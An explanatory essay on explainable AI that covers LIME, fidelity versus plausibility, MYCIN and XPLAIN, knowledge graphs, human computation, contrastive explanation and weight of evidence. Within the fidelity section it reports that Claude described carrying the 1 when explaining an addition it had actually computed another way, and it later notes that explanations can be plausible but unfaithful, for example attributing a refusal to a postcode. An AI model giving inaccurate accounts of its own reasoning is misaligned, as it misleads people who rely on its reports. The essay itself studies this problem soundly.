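# Human explanations of machine decisions, and how knowledge graphs and human computation can supply them

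## Two kinds of explanation for one machine decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies how to give people reasons for what a computer system has decided or recommended. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules, and revived in the 2010s as machine-learning models that nobody can read directly came into wide use. Many of its methods describe a model's arithmetic, which suits an engineer but often does little to help the doctor or loan applicant who must accept or contest the result. One response is to add knowledge from outside the model. This knowledge can come from knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that people have recorded in a form machines can also read, or from people who take part in the system while it runs.

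The book chapter *Who is this Explanation for?* (Celino, 2020) uses a spam filter as its example. The filter labels an email as spam, and the owner of the mailbox has to decide whether to believe it. One explanation would list the classifier's internal numbers, such as its word embeddings, the long rows of figures that represent words inside the model. Another would briefly list the words in the email that pushed the verdict towards spam. Both explanations can be accurate, but the owner can compare only the second with what he or she knows about the sender and the message.

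Celino draws a general distinction from such cases. A machine explanation describes how a model turns its inputs into an output, in the model's own terms. It can be the model itself when that is a small decision tree, but for a large neural network it is usually a simpler model that imitates the network. A human explanation is an account of a machine's output that its intended audience can interpret and act on, so the same text may be a human explanation for one explainee (the person who receives it) but not for another.

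Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The mailbox owner wants to know why the filter caught this email, while a company choosing a filter for its staff wants to know whether it can trust the filter as a whole. For the company, Celino suggests explaining the filter's decision on each email in a representative sample.

### How LIME explains a prediction

Celino takes much of this framework from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is a good example of a machine explanation because it only shows how a model's output depends on its input.

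LIME treats the model, $f$, as a box that it can query but not open. To explain the verdict on an email $x$, it first rewrites the email as a row of ones, one for each word present. It then deletes words at random, many times over, and runs each shortened email $z$ through $f$ to get a probability of spam. Each result receives a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the shortened email and the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. An email that has lost two words therefore counts for more than one that has lost forty. Finally LIME looks for a simple model $g$ that reproduces these results, choosing the one for which this sum is smallest:

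$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad g \in G$$

Here $G$ is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for $g$, and for $\mathcal{L}$ the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

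where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros that records which words survive in $z$. The penalty is zero as long as $g$ uses at most $K$ words and infinite beyond that, which is simply a limit on the length of the list. Finding the best $K$ words exactly is intractable, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits the remaining weights by least squares.

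Suppose a spam filter gives an email a 0.95 probability of being spam. Deleting the word "prize" lowers the probability to 0.30, while deleting "Tuesday" leaves it at 0.95. After thousands of such deletions, "prize" gets a large positive weight and "Tuesday" gets a weight near zero. These weights form a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it moved the output. For photographs, the same procedure greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

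To explain a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues let the user set how many explanations to read. A second algorithm then picks cases one at a time, each time choosing the case whose explanation adds the most important features not yet shown.

From this work Celino draws three demands on any explanation:

- **Local fidelity.** The explanation must match how the model behaves near the case in question. Celino's own wording is that the *prediction* should be valid in that neighbourhood, which is a different condition. In LIME the explanation has to follow the model even where the model is wrong.
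- **Independence of model type.** The method should work on any model, including ones that nobody has built yet.
- **Interpretability.** The explainee must be able to grasp the relation between input and output. Ribeiro and colleagues add that this depends on the reader: a specialist may manage a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features.

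LIME can reveal faults in a classifier that its test accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on posts held back from training. LIME's lists showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects that the researchers collected separately.

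In another test, they deliberately built a bad classifier. Its 20 training photographs showed every wolf on snow and every husky without it, so it learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. There was no comparison group that saw the predictions twice without explanations. Because the classifier was bad, the experiment also doesn't show whether the same explanations would have preserved trust in a good one.

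The method has known limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the model is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear $g$ will fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise from the random deletions because distant samples get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

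### Fidelity and plausibility

The students who saw the snow found the explanation convincing, and it was also correct about the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat these as separate properties. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Other researchers call faithfulness "fidelity", as LIME's inventors do for its local form.

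A language model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be plausible but lack fidelity. When researchers asked the model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model's internal activity followed a different method. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned separately how to do them.

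Jacovi and Goldberg regard such a mismatch as dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible explanation that does not reflect the model's actual reasoning may be the worst case, worse than one the judge would have dismissed.

They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its fidelity by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They say the same of experiments that measure how well people perform with an explanation's help. If a system highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation marks when it was wrong, users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights. They would make better decisions even though the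 highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

A test of fidelity has to change something and observe the effect. One can delete the words that an explanation names and see whether the decision changes, or scramble the model's internal weights and see whether the explanations change. If they stay the same after the weights are scrambled, they were not about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check be able to refute the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere, since a simplification always loses something. They prefer to grade fidelity by model, task and region of the input rather than declare it present or absent.

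An account can meet Celino's definition, in that its audience can interpret and act on it, and still be false about the model, so human explanations need a fidelity check as much as machine explanations do. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because people use explanations to justify and persuade, among other things. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. The punctuation example has utility without fidelity, while a printout of every weight in a neural network would be faithful but not useful.

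### What expert systems left out

LIME's word lists work when the explainee already knows why the words matter. Anyone can see, for example, that "Posting" has no bearing on atheism. More than thirty years before LIME, researchers on expert systems had faced the harder case, in which the explainee lacks that knowledge.

MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics using several hundred rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". When it asked for information, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply and the goal that the rule served. These explanations came straight from the rules in use, so there was little doubt about their fidelity. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes an attempt to teach medical students with them. MYCIN could display the rule "If the patient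 is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline", but it could not justify it. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but this information was not in the program because MYCIN could give correct advice without it.

The experts had not held anything back either. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. The steps between a finding and a conclusion stay the same from patient to patient, so experts stop thinking about them. Other gaps came from the software. MYCIN tried its rules in the order somebody had entered them, so the true answer to "why did you ask about alcoholism before steroids?" could be that one rule had a lower number than another.

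The reasons behind the tetracycline rule continue down to chemical bonding theory, so giving all of them would not help. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a concept they already have. Most people stop at discoloured teeth, and nobody asks why black teeth are undesirable. He also noted that a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students learned to picture bacteria eating glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, and they kept using the picture after biologists had discredited it.

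At MIT, Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reached a similar conclusion about a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. They asked how it worked, what its terms meant, and why a step was reasonable, as in "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The program could translate its own code and a trace of its run into English, but the translation mixed medicine with bookkeeping, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding a condition to a list. It could not give the medical reason for the reduction. Swartout compared the program to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had used the medical reasoning to write the code but had not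 included it in the program.

His solution, a system called XPLAIN, kept the knowledge. Swartout gave it a model of causes and effects in digitalis therapy and general principles, for instance that a doctor should give less of a drug when the patient has a condition that aggravates its dangers. XPLAIN wrote the dosing program from these and stored a record of each step. If a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could explain that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so a patient with low potassium should get a smaller dose. Swartout printed the old and new answers side by side but did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the new ones.

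XPLAIN's justifications had a claim to fidelity that justifications added later lack, because they cited the facts from which XPLAIN had generated its code. MYCIN's justifications had to be added after its rules were written. Looking back on that attempt in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) concluded that such texts do not prove a rule correct. He now called them "post-hoc design rationales", useful for working out later why somebody wrote the rule and for improving it. Attaching outside knowledge to a trained neural network raises the same problem. The knowledge may be true and may make sense of the output, even though the network reached that output by another route. It is then a post-hoc justification, which gives reasons in favour of an output without reporting what produced it.

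### Knowledge graphs and human computation

Clancey described MYCIN's rules as "links without labels". A rule could connect two findings, but the rule language had no way to record what the connection was. Nowhere did the program state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A knowledge graph supplies exactly these labels. It stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and some of what MYCIN lacked would look like this:

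- *E. coli* — is a — bacterium
- white blood count — is a component of — complete blood count
- tetracycline — causes — tooth discoloration
- tooth discoloration — is a kind of — undesirable body change

The subjects and objects are the nodes of the graph, and the relations are its edges. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a knowledge graph as a graph meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world. The last two triples share a node, so a program can follow them from the drug to a reason for withholding it. Public graphs such as DBpedia and Wikidata store general knowledge in this form. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) notes that, unlike a name in plain text, each node stands for one particular thing, so two things with the same name remain distinct.

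A triple states a single fact. A general statement, such as "no drug that causes an undesirable body change is a first choice", needs an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations with rules for reasoning over them. In the tetracycline example, a bare triple also omits the condition that the drug does this damage in growing children, so the representation must include that condition some other way.

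Human computation means giving people the steps of a computation that they do better than machines. For example, a program that sorts photographs might send the ones it cannot classify to several volunteers and use the label that most of them choose. People usually produce labels in these systems, but Celino suggests that they could also produce explanations or judge them.

### Celino's case for involving people

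Celino argues that decision-makers may have no interest in a model's internal workings and no training to understand them. What they can interpret depends on their knowledge of the domain, which the people who build models often lack. Left to themselves, she argues, model builders will write explanations based on how the model works rather than on what the user can understand. They will also neglect findings from philosophy and psychology, including that people prefer explanations to be selective, contrastive and social. She concludes that explainable AI should be human-in-the-loop, meaning that it should be designed for people to take part in the system's operation as well as receive its output.

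Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made the point about model builders in *Explainable AI*. Their subtitle, "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", borrows from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for themselves. They thought AI researchers were likewise designing explanations for themselves. As evidence, they reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the subject, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only four had evaluated their explanations with data from human behavioural studies.

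The list was short, and they called their survey a light scan, but a much larger count had a similar result. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a publication database and could confirm a human evaluation in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because they read only papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms did not include the common phrase "user study". They point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

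These surveys show that model builders seldom check their explanations on people, but not that the unchecked explanations fail. One of the four tested papers on the workshop list, an early version of the LIME paper, was written by computer scientists who cited none of the social science in question, yet Miller and colleagues praise it. They also ask for less than Celino does. They want researchers to adopt existing models of how people explain and to test the results on people at some stage. An automatic method could satisfy both requests, so Celino's further proposal that people should help to produce explanations needs separate support.

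She offers eight proposals in two groups. The first group draws on knowledge that people have already recorded, and the second involves people directly.

| Group | Proposal | What it could add to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded knowledge | Descriptions of datasets | The sources behind an output, so that the explainee can judge them |
| Recorded knowledge | Meanings specific to a community | Words in the audience's own sense: a "pub" is a place to dine in Britain and a bar in Italy |
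| Recorded knowledge | Origin of user-generated data | Who collected what, where and when |
| Recorded knowledge | Knowledge graph as content | The facts that connect input and output, such as a path from a listener's tastes to a radio station |
| Direct involvement | Engagement for data quality | Better data, from knowing what motivates contributors and how reliable each one is |
| Direct involvement | Interaction design | Explanations that people write or check through an interface that holds their attention |
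| Direct involvement | Human and machine confidence | A comparison of the cases a model finds hard with those on which people disagree |
| Direct involvement | Explanation as an incentive | A reason to take part, for instance in deciding what to do about a biased fact |

Celino's chapter is a position paper and contains no new experiments. It illustrates each proposal with earlier work, and Celino was an author of all eight works used. Much of that work had other aims, such as describing datasets for chatbots, judging the quality of volunteers' map data or making questionnaires less tedious, and Celino argues that it can also be applied to explanation. The clearest exception is the radio recommender, which already used its knowledge graph to explain its suggestions.

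## How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed the social science that most papers on the 2017 workshop reading list had ignored, drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect to hear one or two causes out of many, find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes. The survey concentrated on everyday explanations of particular events, which are the closest human counterpart to explaining a single decision by a machine.

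### Contrast

In a well-known story, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, shops. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel with using this story to show that an explanation depends on the alternatives in question. A why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the person asking leaves Q out. Q is called the foil, and it is the outcome that person expected instead of P.

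According to the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "crow" and somebody asks why it did not choose "magpie". The bird's lack of white plumage answers the question. Its beak, feathers and feet also contributed to the label, but they don't explain the choice because a magpie has them too. Likewise, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

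Lipton pointed out that one can fully answer "Why P rather than Q?" without knowing every cause of P, which makes contrast attractive for machines as well as for people. The foil, Q, also shows which part of the model the explainee does not understand. But people often don't state the foil. Reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help, because Lipton showed that the answer would then have to list all the causes of P. A system therefore has to ask for the foil or guess it, and Miller suggests guessing the normal case. For a patient diagnosed with glaucoma, that would be a typical person without the disease. The system must then work out the difference between the two cases, because printing a full explanation for each outcome leaves that to the explainee.

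Some philosophers doubt that contrast needs its own theory. Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that a proper answer to Temple's version would have to explain both P and the absence of Q completely, which is more than the person asked for. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) reports that David-Hillel Ruben is not convinced that causal explanations are always contrastive, and that he thinks traditional theories could deal with contrast even if they were.

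Whether Ruben is right matters little for system design, because knowing the foil shortens the answer under either theory. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber raise an objection that matters more in practice. They hold that some why-questions have no foil, typically when people are curious about how a fact fits into the world rather than surprised by it. A company auditing a spam filter may be asking this kind of question, and would need a fuller explanation than the owner of one mailbox.

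Experimental evidence supports the role of contrast in classification, the task most relevant here. Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why each robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained picked out the features that distinguished one category from another.

### Selection

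Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a short story about a Mr. Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. The psychologist Denis Hilton later diagrammed the story's causal structure, which included more than 20 events and 30 causes. People don't list all of these when they explain the accident. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being Jones's family and complete a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change his route if the story said he took an unusual one home, and the time he left work if it said he left early. When they took the perspective of the teenager's family instead, they more often changed what the teenager did.

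Hilton and Ben Slugoski concluded that people select causes that are abnormal against a shared background. Most people would say that the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, not because the atmosphere contains oxygen. Both were necessary, and the oxygen was the more certain of the two, but it was also present at every other launch. An algorithm that ranked causes only by how far the outcome depended on them would have no basis for ranking the seals above the oxygen. To choose as people do, it would also need a record of what normally happens.

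Miller's survey also includes evidence against very short explanations. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave listeners explanations of a music recommender that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it covered all the underlying causes). Sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and prompted the most requests for clarification. Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best understanding of the recommender, but took more effort to read. Kulesza's group was interested in people who correct a system's mistakes, who may need more than one or two causes even if someone puzzled by a single song does not.

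### Causes and probabilities

A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Miller uses this example to show that a statistical generalisation explains little unless it comes with a cause, such as a badly taught topic.

People also sometimes prefer an explanation with a single cause to a more probable one with several. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants thought pregnancy was a better explanation than the combination of too little exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. But three separate causes are usually less likely than one, so the psychologist Tania Lombrozo thought the participants might simply have been choosing the more probable explanation. In her own version, she told people how common each disease was and set the numbers so that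 the combination was more likely than the single disease. Many still chose the single disease, though fewer than without the numbers, and the combination had to be much more likely before people preferred it. The bias shrank again when she gave them the joint probability directly.

If a mailbox owner asks why a spam filter flagged an email, "95% of emails like this are spam" will not satisfy them. The filter can give a better explanation by citing the word "winner", which is a cause of its verdict. But if the owner then asks why "winner" should count against an email, the filter can only provide another statistic, that most training emails with that word were spam. The cause is that fraudsters lure people with prizes, but the filter works without that information. MYCIN's tetracycline rule also left out the cause that justified it.

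### Fitting the explanation to the listener

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. Somebody works out why an event happened, and then tells somebody else. The telling is a conversation, so he expects it to follow the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk:

- **Quality.** Say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- **Quantity.** Say as much as the listener needs and no more.
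- **Relation.** Be relevant.
- **Manner.** Be clear, brief and orderly.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people explain in this way. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted somebody in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some believed the partner already knew about George's character, and others believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Both groups explained the assault with an unusual fact they thought their partner did not know.

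Listeners rely on these maxims as well. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David pulled both predictions towards the middle. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random. People had evidently assumed that somebody included the facts for a reason. An explanation that lists ten weighted words, seven of which barely matter, could mislead readers in the same way.

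To follow Grice's maxims, a system needs a record of what the explainee knows and what it has already told them. Few systems keep one, although some now adapt to the explainee. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, cite earlier reviews that found most explanation interfaces were still static.

### Computing a contrast with weight of evidence

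Contrast and selection are precise enough to calculate. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, do so with weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised. For a verdict $h$, a foil $h'$ and a piece of evidence $e$, it is

$$\operatorname{woe}(h/h' : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$$

The fraction compares how often the evidence occurs under the verdict with how often it occurs under the foil. Evidence gets a positive weight if it favours the verdict, a negative weight if it favours the foil, and zero if it is equally common under both. The measure applies something like Lipton's difference condition to frequencies.

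Suppose a filter sorts mail into spam, normal mail and promotions, and it has labelled as spam an email containing the words "winner" and "invoice". With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Word | Share of spam | Share of normal mail | Share of promotions | Weight against normal mail | Weight against promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "winner" | 30% | 1% | 25% | log 30 = 3.4 | log 1.2 = 0.2 |
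| "invoice" | 20% | 10% | 2% | log 2 = 0.7 | log 10 = 2.3 |

If the owner asks why the email is not in the inbox, the main reason is "winner". If the owner asks why it is not with the promotions, the main reason is "invoice", because shops advertise prizes but seldom send invoices with their advertisements. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest showing only the evidence with the most weight when there is a lot of it, and mention Good's rule of thumb of a weight of at least 2, which would leave one word in each answer.

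Without a definite foil, the calculation can give an answer that suits neither of the owner's questions. If four-fifths of the mail that isn't spam is normal and one-fifth is promotions, "winner" weighs 1.6 against this mixture and "invoice" weighs 0.9, so neither reaches 2.

Weights of evidence add up. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h' \mid e)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{P(h')} + \operatorname{woe}(h/h' : e)$$

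The first term on the right is the prior log odds, which depend on how common the two classes are. If normal mail is four times as common as spam, that term is log ¼, or −1.4. If the two words occur independently within each class, their weights against normal mail add up to 4.1. Adding the prior log odds gives 2.7, which makes spam about 15 times as likely as normal mail. Keeping the two terms separate matters because people tend to neglect base rates, as Lombrozo's participants did.

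When a model has many classes, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule out the alternatives in steps. An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first give the evidence for a viral rather than a bacterial disease, then for flu rather than other viral diseases. They want an explanation to account for every alternative, which goes further than Miller's finding, so a doctor who only wondered about bronchitis would also have to read about the other diseases.

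Weight of evidence has a fidelity problem when the model is a black box. The frequencies must then come from the model's own verdicts, so the 30% in the table has to be the share of filter-labelled spam that contains "winner". But even these frequencies only show which words occur with a verdict, and those words may not have produced it. Suppose the filter looks only at "winner", and "congratulations" often appears beside it. "Congratulations" will then be more common in the emails labelled spam and will get a positive weight, although deleting it would change nothing. LIME, which does delete words, would give it a weight near zero. Calculating each word's weight given the words already counted fixes the error only if "winner" is counted before "congratulations".

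Alvarez-Melis and colleagues watched ten machine-learning practitioners use the method. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the practitioners thought aloud while answering questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ended up ignoring them or using them wrongly. Even so, they could answer questions in the main task where the priors were relevant. Seven used the step-by-step explanations to answer accurately questions about why the model had ruled out certain categories. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a feature's negative weight with a negative value of the feature.

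The study shows that trained people can use the method, but it did not compare the method with any other. Its participants were also not the people for whom Celino wants human explanations. If practitioners have trouble with prior odds, a loan applicant probably will too, and a number such as 2.3 needs to be put into words before an applicant sees it.

Miller has since proposed a different way of obtaining the foil, which he calls evaluative AI. The decision-maker names the hypotheses worth considering, and the system shows the evidence for and against each without making a recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) implements this with weights of evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends it to images of skin cancer, where the evidence consists of concepts, which are categories with names that people recognise.

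### Approximations presented as explanations

Contrast also exposes a weakness in methods like LIME. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the simple models they produce resemble scientific models more than explanations. Newtonian physics is false at very large and very small scales, yet engineers use it safely because they know where it fails. A specialist can use a local approximation of a neural network in the same way to answer "what if" questions. A layperson who receives the approximation as the explanation does not know where it fails and may apply it to the wrong cases.

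Identifying a creature by its legs and wings illustrates the problem. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings takes it for a bee. Learning that it has three wings doesn't change their mind, since it has probably lost one, but learning that it has two suggests a fly. To believe that it is a spider, they would need to hear that it has both eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "number of wings" can express this, because its importance depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs.

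The weights also depend on a comparison that the explainee seldom hears about. For text, LIME compares the presence of a word with its absence. A salary can't be absent in the same way, so measuring its effect on a loan decision means comparing it with some other salary, and it is unclear which. With photographs, a comparison against plain grey makes grey areas seem unimportant, while a comparison against a blurred copy makes only fine texture seem important. A feature attribution therefore already contains a contrast, but it is a contrast between inputs chosen by the method's designer, whereas the explainee's foil is an outcome.

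Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to give laypeople contrastive explanations, including counterfactual ones, which describe a change to the input that would alter the result. If a system uses an approximation, they want it to show people which cases the approximation covers and why. Their criticism also applies to weight of evidence when someone has to estimate the frequencies for a black box.

### Human habits that a machine should not copy

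Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes human characteristics are desirable in a machine's explanations. Some of the habits in Miller's survey cast doubt on this assumption. People prefer an explanation involving one disease to a more likely one involving a combination of diseases. They also explain things by visible, built-in features and overlook history. When asked why they fear spiders, they are more likely to mention the spiders' legs than their parents' fear of spiders, even though such fears run in families. People also accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences, as Ellen Langer and colleagues found in experiments cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025).

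Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to win trust or prompt some beneficial action. Such an explanation is plausible without being faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg considered dangerous when a judge relies on it. Mittelstadt and colleagues fear that a malicious explainer would exploit such explanations, for example by attributing a decision to an applicant's postcode when the postcode stands in for a legally protected characteristic. They want explanations to be open to argument, so that recipients can challenge the decision as well as understand it.

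The objection applies more strongly to some items on Miller's list than to others. A system can answer the question asked and leave out what the person already knows without saying anything false. Selection is riskier because it can hide an embarrassing cause, though the system can offer the full list of causes on request. Preferring a simple explanation to a more likely one sacrifices truth, but Lombrozo's last experiment suggests that clearer numbers can weaken that preference.

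### Explaining as answering questions

The philosopher Peter Achinstein defined explaining as a social act, in which one person intends to make another understand by correctly answering their question. So the same sentence can be an explanation in one conversation and not in another. Sovrano and Vitali (2022), in *Explanatory artificial intelligence (YAI)*, conclude that the output of an explanation method is only raw material for one. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused because of too many "credit inquiries", but not what an inquiry is, that only "hard" inquiries count, or how to have fewer of them.

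Because a program has no intention to make anyone understand, Sovrano and Vitali instead have it answer the user's explicit question and anticipate implicit ones, such as what a thing is, how it works and what it is for. Their tool, YAI4Hu, extracts a knowledge graph from a system's documentation and the output of its explanation method. Users can type questions or click a term to open an overview.

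They tested it on a loan-approval system and a heart disease predictor, using quizzes with 25 questions in total. An earlier study with more than 60 participants had compared YAI4Hu with a tool that supplied the same documentation in full across hundreds of web pages. The pages contained every answer, but people using them scored significantly lower than people using YAI4Hu, as Grice's maxim of quantity would predict.

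For the 2022 paper, 23 new participants received only the standard explanation of each system's output, with a little context. They did worse than the YAI4Hu users, but the comparison favored YAI4Hu because the standard explanation contained the answers to only five of the 25 questions. On those five questions, the median score with YAI4Hu was higher for the heart-disease predictor and the same for the loan system. The quizzes measured whether people could find information but didn't test whether that information was faithful to the model.

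### Newer tests of Miller's list

Most of the experiments Miller surveyed concerned people explaining things to people. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive explanations from a machine that recommended exercises. The system used a second model to predict what an average person would choose, took that choice as the foil, and explained only how its own recommendation differed. A language model put the differences into words and added common-sense knowledge to connect them. These additions may help the reader, but they are post-hoc justification, because they played no part in producing the recommendation.

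The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. People who received contrastive explanations with a predicted foil became better at doing the task without help than people who received ordinary one-sided explanations, and their decisions with the system's help were no less accurate. Asking participants to choose first, and using their actual choice as the foil, did not further improve learning or accuracy, and it made them feel less competent and less autonomous. The predicted foil's advantage over a random one was only marginally significant, so the evidence is stronger for offering a contrast than for finding exactly the right one. The study measured learning only over the short term.

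*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions from explicitly coded beliefs, goals and preferences. In its example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. When asked why it did so, the agent gives six reasons, including that it wanted kitchen coffee and that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. When asked why it did not fetch a colleague's card instead, it gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. The program finds these two by removing the goals and conditions that both actions share. The shorter answer is still faithful to how the agent chose, because the remaining reasons come from the structure that controls it.

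Tests on 1,000 randomly generated agents confirmed that contrastive explanations are significantly shorter than full ones. Winikoff also found some evidence that human participants preferred the contrastive explanations, trusted the agent more and felt they understood it better. He found no clear benefit in giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse.

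## What a person can do with an explanation

Celino asks that people be able to act on an explanation, and she has in mind a decision-maker who accepts or rejects an output. People affected by decisions act on explanations too. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that a system's builders ask whether it works as intended, while people affected by its decisions are more likely to ask whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time.

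Take a bank that scores loan applications with a simple formula, where income and debt are in thousands of pounds:

$$\text{score} = 0.04 \times \text{income} - 0.06 \times \text{debt} - 1$$

The bank approves applications that score 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 1.6 − 0.9 − 1 = −0.3, which means refusal. The loan officer who reviews this result and the applicant who receives it can each do two things, and each act needs different information:

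| Act | Who acts | What they need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or override the output | Loan officer | Which facts the formula used, and so which ones it left out | The formula has no place for a better job that starts next month |
| Check the output | Loan officer | The values that went in and where they came from | The debt figure comes from a register last updated in March |
| Change the situation | Applicant | A change within the applicant's power that would bring approval | Paying off £5,000 of debt |
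| Contest the decision | Applicant | The data and the rule behind the refusal, in enough detail to find an error or an unlawful factor | The debt of £15,000 includes a loan of £5,000 that the applicant has already repaid |

Advice to pay off £5,000 does not help the officer judge whether the formula is right about this applicant. It is also no use to an applicant who suspects discrimination.

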